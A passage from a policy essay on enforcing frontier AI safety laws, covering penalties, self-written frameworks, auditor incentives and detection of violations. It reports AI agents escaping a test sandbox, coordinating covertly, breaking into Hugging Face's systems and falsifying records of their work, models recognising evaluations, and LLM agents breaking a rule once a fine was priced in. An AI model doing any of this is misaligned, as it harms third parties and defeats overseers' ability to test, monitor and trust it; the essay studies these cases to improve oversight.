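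A company that keeps a model in-house avoids the duties that depend on release, and it can still profit by using the model to write software or speed up its own research. California and New York partly close this gap by requiring large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A developer can set another reasonable schedule itself in California, but needs the regulator's agreement in New York. A smaller developer that never releases its model doesn't have to provide the summaries or the public report. The AI Act generally applies once a provider places a model on the market, and its recitals exclude purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

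Companies have less reason to exploit research exemptions at present, since few universities could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. A company that commissions a New York university to train a model for it would still count as having "initiated the training". If it instead bought a model that the university had trained on its own initiative, the company would have trained nothing and might fall outside the definition of a frontier developer. California's narrow definition of "deploy" offers a more practical way to avoid the rules, because it excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could call a large trial with paying customers an evaluation, and the enforcer would have to prove that the trial's main purpose was something else.

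### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

Both state laws mainly require a developer to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its models. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe in detail how it "handles" them. Neither law sets the thresholds or specifies which safeguards are enough.

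A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework, but it can legally weaken the framework first as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No regulator has to approve the change or accept the justification.

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until it has installed a certain safeguard. A new model fails the test, and the safeguard would take two months to install. If the developer releases the model anyway, it risks a penalty. If it first replaces the promise with one to "apply mitigations appropriate to the risk", it can release the same model with p close to zero. It must still summarise its risk assessments at release and may not lie about them. But the 30-day period could allow it to change the rule, release the model and only then explain the change, unless a court held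 it to the old version until it had published the new one.

If Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause development had been part of a framework under the act, the company could have removed it in the same way. The law may even discourage such pledges. A prosecutor can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to be vague, and the developer with the most demanding framework faces the greatest legal risk.

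The frameworks are still useful because journalists, investors and rival companies can compare them, and a company that removes a safeguard has to give a reason in public. A regulator can also learn from them what good practice looks like before prescribing it. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and could perhaps use it to require more precise frameworks. A legislature that wanted a firmer guarantee would have to write minimum safeguards into the law or require a company to get the regulator's consent before weakening its safeguards.

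### Cheap duties and expensive ones

Publishing a framework might cost a company $1 million in staff and lawyers' time. Anyone can check whether it is on the company's website, so the chance of a penalty for not publishing it could be 90%. To meet the deterrence condition, the fine must then exceed g/p, the savings from not publishing divided by the chance of a penalty, or about $1.1 million.

A duty to delay a model requires a much larger fine. The previous section roughly estimated that a company gains $430 million by avoiding a month's delay, and an outsider can hardly tell whether the company tested for as long as it should have. If p is 10%, the fine has to exceed $4.3 billion. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about right for the first duty but thousands of times too small for this one.

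The state laws therefore seem reasonably well matched to their own penalties, because they mostly require documents. But a duty that usually costs little can become expensive. Reporting a test result costs almost nothing when the model passes, but when it fails, an honest report may force the company to delay the release, either because its framework requires a delay or because customers and politicians object. The company then gains roughly what the delay would have cost by hiding the result, and the penalty needs to match that gain. Fines based on the cost of the paperwork will deter companies from forgetting to report a pass, but they are too small to deter them from concealing a failure.

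### When a weak rule lowers safety

Most people use frontier developers' models through products that other companies build. A legislature might prefer to regulate those companies, since they know their customers and the risks in their field. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how regulating them can make a product less safe than having no rule.

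Their model has a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's system. In Fast Company Middle East, one of the three co-authors uses the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes. The regulator announces minimum levels of safety for one or both firms. The developer then brings the system to a safety level β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more, and the firms share the revenue. In the simplest version, with equal shares, their profits are

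developer: ½ × β₁ − β₀²

specialist: ½ × β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs, so each further improvement is more expensive than the last. Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. At that point, another small improvement would cost a firm as much as its half of the extra revenue.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, a standard the product already meets. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 on its own or give up the business. The specialist would earn 0.245 in revenue at a cost of 0.240, so it stays. The developer saves its whole safety budget and loses only a little revenue, while safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With these numbers, the developer prefers to contribute nothing at any standard between 0.375 and 0.50, and the specialist then does only the minimum, so a lower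 standard in that range would reduce safety further.

The equations give these results for different rules:

| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
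| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A stricter rule on the specialist alone raises safety but takes away the specialist's profit. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in the model, though in this example it makes the developer poorer and the specialist richer. With the right standards for both, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more than it did without regulation.

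The firms gain because each had been paying the full cost of its own safety work and receiving half the benefit. Both would be better off if both did more, but the specialist moves last and would break any promise to do more. The developer knows this, so it holds back too. A binding rule prevents this. Standards of 0.75 and 1.50 would triple safety and leave both firms with exactly the profits they started with, while higher standards would reduce their profits below that level.

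The effect does not depend on the particular numbers chosen here. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over their shares after learning of the 0.49 rule, safety fell to the same level, and the developer took about 88% of the revenue. They also added a second quality, performance, and proved that some weak rule backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation. The gains from regulating both firms require a slightly stricter condition, because the market may already encourage plenty of safety and performance if work on each reinforces the other strongly enough.

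Other assumptions limit what a legislator can learn from the model. It has only one developer and one specialist, so neither can switch to a competitor. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is plausible for clinical notes but much less so when the danger is that an AI system helps a stranger make a weapon. If the market doesn't reward safety at all, companies provide none that a weak rule could reduce. Finally, the model doesn't let the specialist make the system less safe, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that real fine-tuning sometimes does, especially when the system's weights are open. They leave the question of how much weak rules reduce safety to future research, and nobody has yet shown that an actual AI law has had this effect.

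SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind the upstream developer, so they are not the kind of rule that backfires in the model. The closest match would be a law that regulated hospitals' and banks' use of AI but not model developers. Weak rules may also be useful for reasons outside the model. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, would prefer an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, but he thinks light-touch rules may be easier to pass and discusses several ways they could reduce extinction risk.

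For an enforcer, the most important assumption is that penalties are strict enough to make everyone obey. Under the successful pair of standards, the specialist could raise its profit from 0.250 to 0.313 by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1.00, so the arrangement lasts only while the expected penalty exceeds that gain. Under the 0.49 rule, cheating would multiply the specialist's tiny profit by almost 13. If the developer relied on the rule and contributed nothing, and the specialist then ignored it, the product would reach a safety level of only 0.25, half of what the two firms would achieve with no law.

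## Detecting violations

In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that a violator pays a penalty. Someone must first notice the violation and tell the enforcer. This could be the developer, one of its employees, an outside auditor, a government tester, or someone the violation has harmed.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example of how these channels work for AI. OpenAI had several warnings from its own systems, but it needed Hugging Face's help to learn what its agents had done. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

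### The developer's own reports

Self-reporting costs the state very little because developers can see their own training runs, test results and security logs, and they pay for the monitoring. It fails if a developer misses a problem, misjudges it or prefers not to report it.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

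- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew of. It resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July.
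- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** Another alert, this time about unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems, started a new investigation. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack, and it had come across the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

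OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. It had detected odd behaviour three times before the break-in, but the people who saw the alarms treated them as a technical nuisance or an ordinary security problem. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. It also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after learning what to look for.

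Even a company that understands an incident may have no duty to report it. An official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) see the case as evidence that the law needs better rules for sharing information. OpenAI apparently came to a similar view. It had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

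A reporting duty can also reward poor monitoring. SB 53's deadline runs only from discovery, so a company that detects fewer incidents has less to report. Under New York's "reason to believe" test, if an incident like this one had met the threshold, a prosecutor could have argued that the deadline began to run with the warnings in June and July.

Outsiders can do little to check the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to California. When the state publishes its own report on the incidents it hears about, it must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

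More incidents came to light after July, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government websites. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) says OpenAI kept at least one of them quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch and his two co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, but the delay is a serious problem for anyone who relies on self-reporting.

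### Whistleblowers

An employee can see things that never appear in a report, such as a manager cutting a test short or leaving out a bad result. Relying on employees to come forward costs the state almost nothing, but an employee who does so may lose a very well-paid job.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a violation or a serious catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

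In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe the breach.

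The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Other employees can't tell either, so some will now be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. That lowers p even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. SB 53 may not help them much, because its list of protected recipients doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. A legislature could add evaluators to the list, at least those carrying out legally required audits.

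A government could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would come to between $100,000 and $300,000. A senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn more than that in a year, so the reward would hardly make up for a lost career.

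Many insiders speak only after they leave, and even then only in general terms. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and published an article about the company's culture. He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough*. This might prompt a regulator to inspect the company, but the regulator would need dates, documents and a particular broken rule to bring a case.

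### Auditors whom the developer chooses

Outside auditors can have a specialist's skill without an employee's loyalty, but what they see depends on the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They established that some 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

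OpenAI had invited METR to investigate, but it chose the period METR could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also excluded its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and the earlier incidents in training. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, which is what an enforcer would most want to know. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

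METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its work still depended on the company's cooperation, and in a footnote METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting and redacting the report. METR stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it fuller data after it pointed out gaps. Such candor is unusual, but other auditors who hope to be invited back presumably feel the same pressure.

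Audits are less reliable when companies choose and pay their own auditors. A company that needs a clean report will prefer an auditor who is likely to give it one, and if an auditor reports a violation, the company can hire a different one the next year. Strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones, so lenient auditors can come to dominate the market even if nobody pays a bribe.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things at once:

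- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, without telling the auditors which ones (a back-check).
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts.

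The old auditors caught at most 7 of every 59 violations, or about 12%, even if every violation they reported was real. If AI auditors did no better, and every violation they caught led to a fine, the fine would have to exceed about $420 million to deter a developer that gained $50 million by skipping a test.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. The economists introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. AI is also harder to audit than smoke, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while an engineer can measure particulates again with the same instrument. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and only a few organisations can currently examine a frontier model.

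### Paying auditors who miss nothing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) explain in *Both Eyes Open* why paying auditors for each violation they find can backfire. In their model, private regulators decide whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see what kind of regulator they face and then decide whether to develop safely. A good regulator costs more to run, and the government cannot directly tell good regulators from bad ones.

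For example, suppose that thorough work costs a regulator $1 million more per company than careless work, and that the government's payment is $2 million. A company behaves safely if its regulator is thorough, and unsafely if its regulator is careless and would never catch it. The regulator then earns, after the extra cost:

| When the government pays | Thorough regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
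| Only for catching unsafe conduct | −$1 million | $0 |
| Always | $1 million | $2 million |
| Always, unless the regulator misses unsafe conduct | $1 million | $0 |

If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a thorough regulator deters the company, has no one to catch and loses money. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues call these payments "bounty incentives". They recommend "vigilant incentives" (the last row of the table), which reward a regulator when a company is safe as well as when it catches an unsafe one.

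The table assumes that the government always finds out when a regulator has missed something. If it discovers only a quarter of the misses, a careless regulator keeps its $2 million three times out of four, so it expects to earn $1.5 million, more than a thorough one. To make thoroughness pay, the government would have to raise the payment above $4 million or get better at discovering misses, as Gujarat did with its back-checks. Bova and colleagues also stress that a government using private regulators must keep a strong capacity to monitor the market itself.

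In the model, good regulators slow companies down for little benefit when the danger is small and skipping precautions saves a lot of time, so the payments should not be too generous. The journal version, Bova (2024), *Both eyes open*, also reports that the incentives do less good when the market has around 10 AI companies instead of 50. Frontier AI is about as concentrated as the 10-company market.

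Illinois's frontier AI legislation goes further than California's and New York's by requiring independent audits. If developers can choose and directly pay their auditors, Illinois will have the same system that failed in Gujarat, and auditors will have no financial reason to be thorough, since a careless one earns the same fee. The state could fix much of this without spending tax money. An agency could collect the fee from the developer, assign an auditor from an approved list, and have a second team repeat part of the work. It could also withhold some of the fee for a year or two and keep it if someone discovered a violation the auditor should have found.

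California's bill AB 1405, as drafted, would create a public registry in which AI auditors enrol with a state agency and anyone can report their misconduct. A registry helps if an auditor can lose its place for missing something serious, because carelessness then puts its future income at risk. However, the state has to learn about the miss, and complaints only reveal misses that somebody has already noticed. Clients can also shop around among registered auditors. A registry would therefore work better combined with random assignment and back-checks.

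Congress could make both laws irrelevant. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that a leaked draft of a federal bill would bar states from requiring independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin attributes the draft to Anthropic.

### Government tests

A government can also test models itself, at the taxpayer's expense. Britain's AI Security Institute examines some models that developers voluntarily share before release. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. Government testers don't need the developer's business, but they have limited time with the model they receive and learn little about what happened during its training or how the company uses it internally.

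Any test also looks at only a sample of a model's behaviour, so an unsafe model may pass by luck. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a way to discourage companies from gambling on this. A provider pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from a menu. The licence limits what it may earn, depending on the evidence Z from the test. If π(Z) is the amount the licence allows, the regulator designs the menu so that

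expected π(Z) ≤ C

for every provider that breaks the rule, whichever licence it picks. A provider that complies must be able to find a licence whose expected value exceeds C. The violators then stay out of the market by choice.

Suppose that a non-compliant model passes a test at most 60% of the time. Each provider pays a $30 million entry fee and earns $50 million from the licence if its model passes, or nothing if it fails. A violator can expect at most 0.6 × $50 million = $30 million, which only covers its fee. A provider with a compliant model that passes 90% of the time can expect $45 million. The regulator could widen this gap by requiring two independent tests and making the licence worth $83.3 million to a provider that passes both. The violator would still expect at most $30 million, but the compliant provider would expect $67.5 million.

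Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if the non-compliant cases form a closed, convex set, so any mixture of non-compliant models must also be non-compliant. A checklist can easily break this condition. Suppose a service must score above 65 on both privacy and accuracy. One model scores 100 on privacy and 40 on accuracy, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of them at random averages 70 on both criteria and passes, although it has improved neither model. The regulator can block this by treating every such mixture as a violation, but then it also shuts out an honest provider whose model scores 70 on both.

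The mechanism needs no access to a model's inner workings, so a regulator can use it even when those are trade secrets. But it assumes that providers are rational and make their money from the licensed service. A developer that mainly wants to use a model for its own research would lose nothing by staying out of the market. The mechanism also assumes that the model behaves the same way during the test and afterwards.

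American regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving schedule. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and switched the emission controls fully on, then turned them down in normal driving. The cars passed their official tests for years while emitting up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

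The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, uncovered Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests while trying to show that diesel cars in America were cleaner than those in Europe. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments for the group and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so road conditions could not explain the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but emissions were still too high when California's regulators retested them. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

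An AI developer could cheat in the same way, by training a model to behave better when a prompt looks like a known safety test. A model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during evaluations that it thought someone was testing it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to alter the records of their own work. METR found that they had falsified about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only in small places. A tester therefore needs some unpublished tests, records that the model cannot reach, and a sample of how the model behaves with real users, which is the equivalent of driving the car on the road.

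### Victims and outside researchers

Hugging Face investigated the intrusion into its systems at its own expense. It detected the intrusion, stopped it and went to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its evidence was valuable partly because OpenAI did not control it. Auditors, whistleblowers and the developer's own staff may all depend on the same company logs, so a gap in the logs can mislead all of them.

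But Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff can recognise an attack by AI agents. A small charity might have noticed nothing. Even Hugging Face could not name the attacker until OpenAI contacted it. Many violations also have no victim at the time. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons knowledge and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company has reason to complain.

Researchers and campaigners can find some violations by comparing what a company promised with what it published. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this to OpenAI twice in 2026. In February it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this interpretation but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In September the group said that OpenAI had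 failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Donors pay for most of this work, which costs far less than an audit. It can catch a missing document, but it cannot show whether a published one is true. It also works only if the company has made a specific promise, which gives developers another reason to write vague frameworks.

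### What is unknown about p

Nobody knows how likely an AI developer is to be penalized for a violation, because a penalty depends on several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone outside the responsible team notices the violation, an 80% chance that the news then reaches the regulator, a 50% chance that the law covers it, and a 50% chance that the regulator can prove it and impose a penalty. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, the figure used in the earlier examples. All four numbers are guesses. In the Hugging Face case, the first two steps happened, but on the state's reading SB 53 did not cover the case, so the chance of a penalty for not reporting it to California was zero.

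Counts of known incidents are a poor measure of violations. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California's attorney general refers to 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Many of these probably broke no law, and neither count includes undetected incidents. A rising count could mean that developers have become more careless or that people are looking harder.

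An enforcer could estimate how many violations go undetected with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose auditors find 40 violations and whistleblowers report 30, with 12 on both lists. The auditors found 12 of the whistleblowers' 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all violations, the total is about 100, of which 42 are on neither list. The method requires the two lists to be independent. In AI they probably would not be, because well-known incidents end up on both, which would make the estimate too low.

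Random inspections would give a better estimate, as they did in Gujarat, because they also cover companies that nobody suspects. But there are so few frontier models that the estimate would remain rough for years. A regulator that inspected 20 randomly chosen releases and found no violations could be 95% confident only that the true violation rate was below about 14%. Deterrence also depends on what developers believe p is, which inspections can't measure.

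## Setting penalties that exceed the gain

If we guess that a violator has a 10% chance of having to pay, a penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter the violation. The fines in today's AI laws are far smaller than that for any duty that delays a release.

### The maximum fines

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The penalty applies when a developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. New York will penalise the same conduct from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). In both states the amount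 depends on the severity of the violation.

Both states started with higher maximum fines. New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster notes. Amendments also cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The older New York text, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), also let the attorney general ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The amended section provides only for the fine, though the attorney general could still seek an injunction under New York's general law against repeated illegality in business.

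In the European Union, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

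Several American bills would charge by the day:

- Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives its maximum as $250,000 per violation per day.
- The Frontier Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would allow $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).
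- A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum of $1 million a day for refusing to take part in a federal testing programme, or for releasing a model without complying with it, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.
- Another federal bill would charge at least $100,000 a day if a developer denied the National Security Agency access for testing and kept the model available, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.
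- New York legislators have proposed a "RAISE Act 2.0" with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

The last column of this table shows the largest gain that each penalty could deter, which is the penalty for one 30-day violation multiplied by a 10% chance of paying it.

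| Law or bill | Status | Penalty | For one 30-day violation | Gain it deters at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million or $3 million | $100,000 or $300,000 |
| AI Act | In force | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $270 million if turnover is $9 billion | $27 million |
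| Schatz-Warner bill | Proposed | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | $7.5 million | $750,000 |
| Frontier Act | Proposed | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $30 million | $3 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposed | At least $1 million a day | At least $30 million | At least $3 million |
| Security agency testing bill | Proposed | At least $100,000 a day | At least $3 million | At least $300,000 |
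| RAISE Act 2.0 | Proposed | Up to $1 million a day, then $3 million | $30 million or $90 million | $3 million or $9 million |

### Fines against a month's delay

A month's delay would have cost Anthropic $3.2 billion in revenue. If all of that counted as gain, a penalty would have to exceed $32 billion at p = 10%. Using the reduced estimate of $430 million, the penalty would have to exceed $4.3 billion, and California's attorney general would need to prove more than 4,300 separate violations to reach that sum.

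The European fine is much larger but still too small. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its turnover for the year was lower because it earned much less in earlier months. A fine of 3% of that turnover would therefore be under $270 million. That is less than even the reduced estimate of the gain, so the fine would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it.

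The true maximum was probably closer to half of that. Anthropic has said its run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. If it rose in a straight line to $9 billion, the company took in about $5 billion during the year, and 3% of that is $150 million.

Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover weakens it most for the fastest-growing companies. If a company's revenue has multiplied by k since the reference year, a 3% fine is only 3%/k of its current revenue. Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion by May 2026, more than five times December's figure. At that rate the company took in about $129 million a day, so it could have earned the $270 million in just over two days.

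The maximum fine also depends on the date of the decision. In European competition law, the "preceding" year is normally the one before the Commission's decision. If the same reading applies here, the maximum rises when a case against a growing company takes longer. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $5 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026, and breaks the rules in 2026. It could be fined up to $150 million if the decision came in December 2026, and up to $1.2 billion if it came a month later. A legislature could prevent this by basing the maximum on the highest annualised turnover between the violation and the decision.

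Basing fines on a percentage of turnover also means that companies can face very different fines for similar violations. Alphabet, which owns Google, had turnover of about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. If the Commission counted the whole group, 3% would be $10.5 billion, enough to deter a $430 million gain at p = 10%. A specialised AI company could gain as much from the same shortcut and face a much smaller fine.

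How a law counts violations can matter more than the amount it sets for each one. The US Clean Air Act allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 for every car that Volkswagen sold with its cheating software. American regulators first accused the company over about 482,000 cars, so the maximum penalty was about $18 billion. SB 53 has no comparable rule for counting users or copies of a model, and a court might treat releasing a model in breach of a framework as one violation, however many people use it.

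### Where a small fine is enough

A fine of around $1 million is roughly enough to offset the gain from breaking the cheap disclosure duties that make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as the earlier example of publishing a framework showed. A lawsuit also brings legal fees and embarrassment, which may make up any shortfall.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million whether a developer forgets to upload a document or conceals a dangerous test result. A legislature could keep the small fines for paperwork violations and set a much higher maximum for deception and for releasing a model without a promised safeguard.

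A fine that is too small may be worse than none, because people can start to treat it as a price. "A Fine Is a Price" (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes the best-known case. Some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents a small amount for collecting their children late, and late collections roughly doubled. They stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Apparently, parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and felt less bad once they could pay for the extra time.

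### Penalties when an AI agent makes the decision

Companies have begun to let AI agents make purchasing and similar decisions, so it matters how the agents respond to a fine. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to buy toner cartridges and keep costs down. A state environmental rule required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with ISO 14001 certification, an international standard for environmental management. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

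The prompt either mentioned no penalties or described one of three levels of enforcement: a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" audit, or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" audit. Under the deterrence condition, the smallest fine could not make compliance more profitable, because it only equalled the amount saved by breaking the rule. The largest fine could, if the chance of being fined was above one third.

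When the prompt stated the rule as a command without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding the smallest fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4. Gemini returned to 100% under the largest fine. When the prompt stated only that the regulation existed, adding the smallest fine reduced compliance in half the models. Kimi K2.5 fell from 93% to 40% and Grok 4.1 Fast from 60% to 8%.

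Five models stayed at 100% compliance when the small fine accompanied a command, so the results don't support the claim Okamoto and her co-authors make in their introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models. They ran each combination only 25 times, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so chance may explain some of the smaller drops, but not the large ones.

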